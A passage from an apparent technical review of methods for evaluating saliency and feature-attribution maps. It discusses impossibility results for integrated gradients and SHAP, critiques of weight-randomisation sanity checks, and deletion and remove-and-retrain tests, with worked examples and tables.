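The two networks at the bottom of the table also had the clearest gradient maps, and they kept the most accuracy when Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels with the lowest scores. Their maps even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. A map from a different model can apparently do well in such a test by describing the data. But the gradient penalty worked without explicitly training the network on density, so smoother gradients may explain part of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients or to use networks trained with one of these two methods.

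### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Integrated gradients also has a limitation, which it shares with SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's effect over all orders of switching features on. Both methods are complete. Both are also linear as Bilodeau and colleagues define it, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same score as it would for its own function alone.

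These properties together fix the score for any model that depends on one feature. The score must be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever the function does in between. The models below all output 1 at x = 1, and the baseline is 0:

| Model | Slope at x = 1 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5x − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 − 1.5x + 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 1 | −1 |

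One ReLU is enough to make a model's score and its behavior disagree in either of two ways. The top two models have the same score, but raising x increases one output and decreases the other. The models x and 2 − 1.5x + 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) give the same output for every x above 0.8, but their scores there have opposite signs.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this construction. A user looks only at the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near x, for example whether the output rises or falls with feature j. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with the other. For every complete and linear method and every way of reading its scores,

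specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around x, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain the behaviours in question near x, combined with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

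The result concerns the worst case among all models in the class, which a trained network may not resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. With a suitable baseline, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to tell from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output, and another was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. Every method was near chance on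 images. But the image tasks concerned single pixels, and people mostly read saliency maps by region, so these results are less relevant to how the maps are usually used.

### Escape routes and replies

The most direct way around the problem is to choose a question that can be answered with the method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. If the model is linear, all the usual methods work.

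Another option is to query the model itself. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random trial then has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five trials have a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, the chance per trial falls to 0.4¹⁰, and about 20,000 trials are needed. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out this approach for all the pixels of a photograph at once.

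The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. It does not show that completeness and linearity conflict, since integrated gradients satisfies both. Later authors have sometimes described it as a clash between desirable properties, as when Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that failure on complex functions is unsurprising, and proves that ordinary attribution fails even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. The objection underrates the original result, because the counterexamples in the table need only a function with one bend.

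Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the problem lies in the requirements placed on attribution methods. They show that on smooth models, if a method is complete and linear, gives zero to irrelevant features, and has scores that vary smoothly with the model, those scores must stay close to the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. The permitted gap grows with the model's curvature and the number of features, so the bound guarantees little for a photograph and a highly curved network. They keep linearity, drop the other two requirements, and build scores from simple box-shaped functions. In their two-feature example, a feature's score is the model's average output with that feature held fixed. For the model f = x₁ at x₁ = 1, x₁ gets a score of 1 and the irrelevant x₂ gets ½, so dropping the two requirements does not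 by itself make scores easier to interpret.

The same caution applies to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its internal representations and weights. It is neither complete nor linear, because only the differences between its scores matter. The impossibility theorem does not apply to it, but this does not prove that its results are correct answers to questions about behaviour.

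The broadest later result, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), also covers the plain gradient. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. It proves for tabular data that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small enough gradients and low enough curvature, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow enough. The paper suggests giving users a guarantee of the model's smoothness or stability along with the explanation, though such a guarantee would be hard to obtain for a large image classifier.

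Comparing several methods does not overcome these limits. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. When the methods agreed more with each other, they did not match the measured effects more closely. SHAP contained some information about whether a feature raised or lowered the output, but only for individual inputs, and averaging over inputs removed it.

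## Objections to the randomisation tests and the repaired versions

Most researchers agree that a map should depend on the weights of the network it explains, but they disagree about whether the weight randomisation test measures this dependence properly. Critics have objected to how the test compares maps, the images it uses and the order in which it randomises the layers. These objections answer the criticism of some methods, but not the criticism that the positive-only rule and guided backpropagation produce maps that hardly depend on the class.

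### Signs and blank pixels

The earliest objection is older than *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself. In a workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that trained and random networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about*, whose full title repeats that of the workshop paper. They computed integrated gradients for 50 MNIST digits and compared the maps in three ways:

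| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | close to 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

Blank pixels produce most of the correlation in the top row, because they score zero in every network. They make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, which is enough to give two otherwise unrelated maps a rank correlation of 0.98.

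The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from the digit itself. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied each digit by two unrelated random vectors, and the absolute values of the two products had an average correlation of 0.424 over the pixels that were not black. The maps from the trained and random networks were therefore about as similar as maps made from unrelated random vectors.

Adebayo and colleagues responded to the objection by adding signed correlations to the full paper. Numerically, the objection holds for integrated gradients and gradient times input, but it is less clear what a viewer would notice. In signed pictures, the trained network's map marked whole strokes of a digit, while the random networks' maps were broken into pieces. Sundararajan and Taly concede that nobody had studied how people read such differences, and they did not claim to show that the method is trustworthy.

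Restoring the signs does not help the positive-only rule, which produces no negative scores when the logit is positive. It does not help guided backpropagation either, whose maps stayed identical, signs included, when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16.

### Pictures with a single object

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it. Their attribution maps may then look alike even if the attribution method is faithful to both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the maps, so a comparison on one task mixes the two influences.

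They propose averaging over tasks. If Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one, the effect of training on the map for image x is

effect(x) = Σₜ (map(x, Mₜ) − map(x, M′)) × P(t | x)

where P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t.

For their first experiment, Yona and Greenfeld invented a second task for MNIST. They deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability ½ and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit has a ⅔ probability of coming from the ordinary task and a ⅓ probability of coming from the new one. So even if the maps from trained and random networks were the same on the ordinary task, a difference on the new task would make the average effect non-zero. Guided backpropagation's maps for intact digits differed clearly between the network trained on the new task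 and a random one.

Two further experiments put more than one object into each picture:

- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
- They placed two small photographs from TinyImageNet side by side. One showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and determined the label. The other showed an irrelevant object, such as a baboon or a payphone. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77. Its maps marked only the relevant photograph, whereas the maps for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning marked both.

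The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both succeeded in these experiments. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

The experiments refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights, which Adebayo and colleagues have since withdrawn. But the evidence is a set of example pictures for two methods, judged by eye, and the networks compared differed in every layer. A network whose task does not require recognising baboons can stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation can show that. The tasks do not test whether guided backpropagation's maps depend on the last layers, or whether they change with the class within one network.

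### Text instead of photographs

The results also vary with the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised an Inception network from the top down and computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. The maps kept the structure of the photograph when the multiplication was included. Without it, they looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM was almost halved.

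Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After the model's weights were randomised, the maps were unlike the originals whether or not they were multiplied by the input, with a median cosine similarity close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores. Under random weights, the positive and negative scores largely cancel, so the sum retains little of the input. The outline of a photograph survives because each pixel keeps a separate score in the map.

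This explains why the photograph's outline has no counterpart in text, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of data because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they applied signed rank correlation to the image maps, it also fell to about zero once the last layer was random, with or without the multiplication. The text results are also noisy when sentences are short. For seven tokens, the rank correlation of two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of 0.41, so a result from a single sentence is weak evidence.

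The multiplication is also irrelevant to guided backpropagation, which does not use it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the maps from all methods without it changed with the weights, except for methods that modify the gradient during backpropagation.

### Why noise scores best

Binder and colleagues made the most far-reaching criticism in their paper on top-down randomisation, published in its final form in 2023. Several of them had developed LRP, one of the methods the test counts against, but their arguments can be checked without relying on LRP.

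Their first target is the measure of similarity. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM(A, B) = (2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

Here μA and μB are the average scores in the two patches, σA² and σB² are the variances, and σAB is the covariance, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first factor compares the patches' averages, and the second compares their patterns.

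The test rewards a low SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. As long as the covariance is not negative, the score is lowest when σAB is zero, and its absolute value is then at most

C₂ / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

If two maps scaled from 0 to 1 each have a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is zero, their structural similarity (SSIM) is at most about 0.01, using the usual C₂ of 0.0009. Random numbers have a covariance of zero on average, and the randomisation test rewards low similarity, so a method that outputs random numbers gets a nearly perfect score even though it ignores both the network and the photograph.

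Noise also improves the score of a method whose maps contain information. Suppose a method's maps consist of a pattern with variance 1, which does not change when the weights are randomised, plus independent noise with variance 3. If the averages are equal and the constants negligible, SSIM is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The pattern alone would score 1, so the noise makes the method appear to respond strongly to the weights.

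Binder and colleagues prove similar results for two other measures, rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps. Before comparing maps, they divide each one by the root mean square of its scores. They advise against dividing by the largest score, because a single extreme pixel then affects the whole map. After their normalisation, two unrelated maps that average zero have a mean squared difference of 2, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

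Gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, which may explain why gradient methods do so well in the randomisation test. But the fluctuations are true derivatives of the network, and Smilkov and colleagues had acknowledged that such speckle might be accurate. The proof shows only that a low SSIM cannot distinguish a real response to the weights from noise. Noise can help a method pass but cannot make a responsive method fail, so the proof casts more doubt on the good results of noisy methods than on the bad results of smooth ones.

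### What randomising from the top leaves intact

The other half of the criticism concerns the failures. When the upper layers are random and the lower ones are not, the network is

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the random upper ones. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then keep part of its old appearance, for three reasons.

**Intact lower layers.** If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and drew five sets of random weights for the rest. They used photographs of a fish, a golf ball and a church. The LRP maps still marked the surface of a lake, skin and grass as irrelevant, and the outline of the fish, the flagstick and the ball remained visible. A map of the activations at layer 12 already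 showed much of this structure.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows the same sequence for a newer attribution method. As the weights of VGG-16 were randomised from the top layer down, the shape of a sea lion disappeared from the map before the edges did, because the layers that detect edges were still intact. The paper treats this gradual decline as evidence that the method depends on the weights at several depths.

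**Skip connections.** A ResNet contains skip connections, which copy activations past a group of layers. Randomising a layer inside the group leaves the copied activations unchanged, so part of the output is roughly independent of the random weights. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a single convolutional layer were clearly correlated. The LRP map hardly changed, which is appropriate because the network still computed much the same thing. This argument is strongest when only one layer is random. It is weaker for the cascading version, which randomises the final layer first, so the logits no longer have any learned connection with their classes.

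**Strong activations.** Large activations are likely to matter to the next neuron even if its weights are random. Take a group of strong activations, each at least K times as large as any in a second, weak group, and let r be the number of weak activations per strong one. The weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero. Given that the strong group raises the neuron's input, the probability that the weak group raises it by at least as much is no more than

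½ − (1/π) × arctan(K / √r)

For two groups of equal size and a tenfold gap, this comes to about 3%. A few more cases show how the bound behaves:

| Gap in activation, K | Weak activations per strong one, r | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 25 | 15% |

Binder and colleagues estimated the gaps from the activations of three trained networks and found that the probabilities were low in practice. They then argued that a larger contribution to a neuron usually receives a larger score. They proved this for gradient times input, the alpha-beta rule and Shapley values (the game-theoretic scores behind SHAP) by comparing two positive contributions to the same neuron.

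The bound applies to one neuron, and its extension to a whole network rests on examples. The bound also limits only the size of the contributions, not their signs. Suppose two activations are 10 and 1. Random weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give contributions of 5 and −0.5, while weights of −0.5 and 0.5 give −5 and 0.5. The larger activation makes the larger contribution in absolute value both times, but both signs change. For a signed method, the argument therefore predicts similar absolute values but allows a signed correlation of zero, which fits the results for integrated gradients.

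The argument is stronger for the positive-only rule, because its maps have no signs that could flip. It may well explain some of the similarity that Sixt and colleagues measured. But Zheng and colleagues found that maps could also stay similar when relevance was propagated back only from small activations, so strong activations cannot be the whole explanation.

### The opposite ranking under occlusion

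Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between randomisation and occlusion tests. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the randomisation test, they randomised each network one block at a time, from the final layer down, and measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and new maps. For the occlusion test, they took the 30 patches with the highest average scores, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly.

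The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite order. Guided backpropagation did worse in the randomisation test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than those three.

A map can do well under occlusion just by finding the main object, as guided backpropagation had already done in the test by Gu and colleagues. The reversed ranking therefore shows that the methods have different strengths, but it is not evidence that a guided backpropagation map explains the choice of class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion creates unnatural images and that its results depend on what replaces the patches. They still prefer it to randomisation because it is done on the trained network, and nobody deploys a network with random upper layers.

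They still accept the principle behind the randomisation test. In their view, it can show whether a map responds to the weights, but the amount of similarity should not be used to rank the methods that do respond. The published version also warns that anyone who tunes an attribution method to do well in the test may end up choosing the noisiest settings.

The yes-or-no reading correctly limits what the score can prove. Taken literally, though, it makes the test very weak, since even a map that changes by 1% passes. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

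Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to make the amount of change more meaningful. The first compares maps only at pixels to which the intact layers respond. The second removes the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections and checks only whether the rest changes. They acknowledge that both are hard to define in general, or would need a separate version for each architecture.

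### Averaging away the noise

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new tests based on the criticism. Weber and Lapuschkin worked on both this paper and the earlier one by Binder and colleagues.

The smooth version of the test averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network's maps with the randomised network's. Fifty copies were enough for stable results. For the plain gradient, the smooth test amounts to running the ordinary test on SmoothGrad.

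If noise had made the gradient methods look responsive, averaging should raise the similarity of their maps. It did, while the maps of guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule hardly changed. The differences between the methods also shrank, but only a little:

| Network | Largest SSIM gap between methods, one copy | With 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 0.38 | about 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | about 0.50 | about 0.46 |

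This confirms the direction of the noise effect and suggests that the effect is modest. In the earlier example with noise of variance 3, averaging 50 independent copies would raise SSIM from 0.25 to 0.94. The gap changed much less than that. The noise in real maps may be partly the same in every copy, and averaging cannot remove the shared part, so the remaining gap is only an upper limit on the real difference.

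It is also debatable whether a test should remove the noise. Hedström and colleagues point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the method. A doctor who looks at a plain gradient map sees the noise, so a test of a cleaned-up map would not evaluate what the doctor sees.

### Measuring the rise in entropy

Their other test avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

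ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have about the same score and high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The test then randomises the whole network and reports the relative rise,

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

If 90% of a map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation changes the shares to 50% each, the entropy rises by 113%, to 0.69. The reasoning is that a random network produces a less informative output, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. A method that returns pure noise has the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it no longer gets a perfect score.

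Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method ranked best in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had reported. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

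The histogram ignores where the scores are, which is a serious weakness. A method could mark the top left of the photograph for the trained network and the bottom right for the random one. If the score values were the same, the rise in entropy would be zero, although the map had changed completely.

A method can also score better because of a change that has little to do with the class. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation shows roughly the whole image for a random network and mainly its edges for a trained one. An image with many shades has a higher entropy than a few edges on an even background, which may be why guided backpropagation does well in the new ranking. The new ranking measures a different kind of change from the old one, so it does not overturn it.

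Hedström and colleagues compared the tests using a benchmark that some of them had published earlier. It measures whether a test's results stay stable when the inputs or weights change slightly and differ when they change drastically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings. In every setting, one of the two new tests scored highest, the entropy test in nine and the smooth test in seven. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the highest scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.74, so the repairs help but leave the test far from dependable.

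### The order of the layers

Binder and colleagues proposed randomising from the bottom up instead, since this destroys the strong activations at their source. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders. In both, the network's accuracy fell to chance once a single layer was randomised. But with bottom-up randomisation, the maps changed faster and the methods differed less from one another. The positive-only rule and guided backpropagation, which had seemed to depend very little on the weights, now appeared to respond to them.

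Even if the criticism of these methods is right, randomising the lowest layer should change the map, because under the positive-only rule the layers near the pixels determine its proportions, however little the upper layers matter. A test that starts from the bottom can therefore show that a map depends on some of the weights, but not whether it depends on the last layers. The same applies to any test that compares only the trained network with a fully random one, including the entropy test.

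Papers on newer methods often run only the easier test. *P-TAME* (2025) reports that its maps for a ResNet-50 pass because SSIM drops sharply when randomisation starts from the bottom. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is more thorough, randomising layers from the top down, from the bottom up and individually.

### Recent comparisons of maps and of calculations

The result of a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure, as *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found with a vision transformer for medical images. The model's built-in maps appeared to clearly fail when judged by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the original maps and those produced after full randomisation. However, the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

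The cosine is high because the maps are smooth and never negative. Two unrelated maps whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, because every score is close to 1. Integrated gradients had a much lower cosine in the same experiment, 0.628, but its scores can be negative, so the two figures are not comparable. The yes-or-no test therefore needs a baseline similarity for unrelated maps of the same kind.

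*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which comes partly from the Berlin institutions where much of the work on LRP took place, compares networks by their backward passes instead of their maps. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players choose routes from the output to the pixels. Each attribution rule corresponds to a distribution over routes, and the map shows how much weight arrives at each pixel. The paper measures the Hellinger distance between two networks' route distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike.

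A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons shows how that can happen. Suppose each hidden neuron divides its relevance equally between the pixels. In the trained network, 90% of the relevance passes through the first neuron, and in the randomised one, 90% passes through the second. The Hellinger distance between the routes is 0.63, but both maps are (½, ½), because the last step of the backward calculation removes the difference. Researchers who study the routes, for example to find important neurons, can use that difference. Someone who sees only the map cannot, so the result does not answer the objection to the map.

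### How far the objections reach the random-class result

The objections to randomised networks mostly do not apply to the random-class experiment of Sixt and colleagues, which left every weight unchanged. Some of the reasoning still applies, because noise could have lowered the SSIM of the gradient methods and made them look more sensitive to the class than they are. But noise cannot explain why the positive-only rule scored close to 1, and two classes can share layers without their maps being nearly identical.

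Yona and Greenfeld's objection about single objects is the most relevant here. Gu and colleagues' test on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant meets this objection for the positive-only rule, because the ordinary maps failed to separate the two animals. Yona and Greenfeld's own two-object pictures would allow the same check on guided backpropagation, but they compared different networks and did not compare one network's maps for two classes.

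The random-class comparison is a fairer test when the two classes have clearly different evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used this comparison and the entropy test on satellite and aerial images, warns that when labels depend on each other, the maps for the two classes can be very similar because a class they share dominates both. In that case, high similarity between the maps may be correct.

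## Evidence from removing parts of the input

Removal tests alter the photograph without changing the trained network. If a map correctly ranks the pixels the network relies on, deleting the top-ranked ones should make the class's score fall quickly. The blurring and patch-replacement experiments in earlier sections were removal tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did well in them despite failing randomisation tests.

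### The deletion curve and its area

Researchers call the basic procedure pixel flipping or deletion:

1. Rank the features by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top feature with a filler, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph.
3. Run the network again and record the class's score.
4. Continue with the next feature in the ranking.

The recorded scores form a curve, and a smaller area under it means a better map. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use the area over the curve instead, so larger values are better. For L deletions it is

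AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (S(x) − S(x with the top k features replaced)), with k running from 0 to L

averaged over all images.

Take the model S = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄ and the input (4, 1, 1, 0.25), for which S is 10. The features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, and gradient times input ranks them in that order. The plain gradient ranks them by weight: x₄, x₂, x₃, x₁. With zero as the filler, the score falls as follows:

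| Ranking | Start | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Plain gradient | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5.8 |

Gradient times input has the higher area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), 6 compared with 4.2, because setting a feature to zero removes exactly its contribution. This version of the test therefore measures contribution rather than sensitivity.

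The insertion test starts from an image made only of filler and restores the top-ranked features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Insertion and deletion can disagree because they show the network different images. If the output is the larger of two features that both equal 1, deleting one changes nothing, but inserting one restores the whole output. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the two areas add up to 1 when both tests use the same filler. This holds for their formula only because the formula deletes the lowest-ranked features first.

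### LRP, gradients and DeconvNet on three datasets

In a 2017 journal paper, Samek and colleagues tested two ready-made networks. They tested the first on 5,040 ImageNet photographs. The second had been trained to recognise scenes from the MIT Places collection, and they tested it on 5,040 photographs from that collection and 5,040 from SUN397. In each photograph they replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, which altered 15.7% of the picture. They repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the random colours.

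LRP had the largest area over the curve on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. DeconvNet came second and clearly beat a random order. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs were too unlike the training data for the derivatives to be very meaningful.

The comparison favoured LRP partly because LRP's scores kept their signs, while the other two methods combined the colour channels into a single unsigned number. An unsigned ranking can put evidence against the class near the top, and deleting that evidence raises the class score. Samek and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradient measures how the class score would change if a pixel changed, which is slightly different from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

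A second measure was file size, on the view that a good map is sparse and free of noise. On ImageNet, the compressed maps averaged 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for DeconvNet and 177 for the gradient. But a blank map would be smaller than any of these, so file size measures only how sparse and noise-free a map is.

### Why the score may fall for the wrong reason

A photograph with 100 patches of coloured noise resembles nothing in the training data. The network's score for it may fall because the patches removed the evidence, or because the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar images.

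Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still in the damaged photographs, but the original network could not use it.

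This weakness can make a method look better than it is. In a comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the score then levelled off. Integrated gradients would have ranked first if the test had stopped early. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing the object.

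### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from random weights on the altered images. If the map had found the important pixels, the new networks should classify poorly. The team tested 18 methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), and trained five networks for each setting.

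The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removal of the top 90%. Lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
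| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The methods in the last two rows compute the plain gradient on 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. On Birdsnap, the new networks still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost as high as with undamaged photographs.

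Hooker and colleagues write that the three single-map methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10% removal on all three datasets. The signs of the scores account for part of the failure. When Hooker and colleagues squared the single maps, which ranks pixels by absolute value, all three methods did slightly better than random. People often display absolute values, so the squared result is closer to what they see.

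Squaring alone does not explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) shows how much the shape of the removed region matters. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after deleting a random half of the pixels, but 28% after deleting one randomly placed rectangle of the same area. The network was not used to choose the pixels in either case. Deleting scattered pixels does little harm because the neighbouring pixels contain most of the same information.

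Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running the test. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Smoothness may therefore explain some of the two averaged methods' lead, although a map that correctly marks an object will also be compact. A random rectangle would be a fairer control for smooth maps than a random ranking of single pixels, which is too weak.

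Retraining also lets the new network identify the class from the outline of the removed pixels, which penalises a map that traces the object precisely. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses this with a variant called ROAD, which replaces the removed pixels with noisy averages of the surrounding ones to disguise the outline. In Song and colleagues' comparisons, blurring the maps still improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 cases.

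### Whether a retrained network can test the original

The map explains the original network, but ROAR tests a retrained one. *GANMEX* (2020) raises this objection and argues that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, they expect accuracy to fall sharply once all the pixels carrying that information are removed.

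Suppose a faithful map marks the watermark that the classifier used to recognise horses. After the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, and accuracy hardly changes. ROAR would then give a poor result to a map that had shown exactly what the user needed to know.

Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example has a similar difficulty. It has 16 features, four of which carry the signal, and all 16 share a source of noise. To create the worst possible ranking, they put the 12 features without signal first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had gone. They take this as proof that retraining is needed. But the original model had used the features without signal to cancel the shared noise, as in the two-input example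 behind PatternNet, so removing them did damage it. Retraining correctly shows which features carry the signal in the data, but it is misleading about which features the original model used.

### How the filler changes the ranking

Without retraining, the result depends on the value that replaces a deleted feature. In the four-feature example, suppose that deleting a feature lowers it by 1 instead of setting it to zero. The plain gradient's ranking then produces the scores 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0, and gradient times input produces 10, 9, 6, 4 and 0. The two methods have swapped results, although the model, input and maps are the same.

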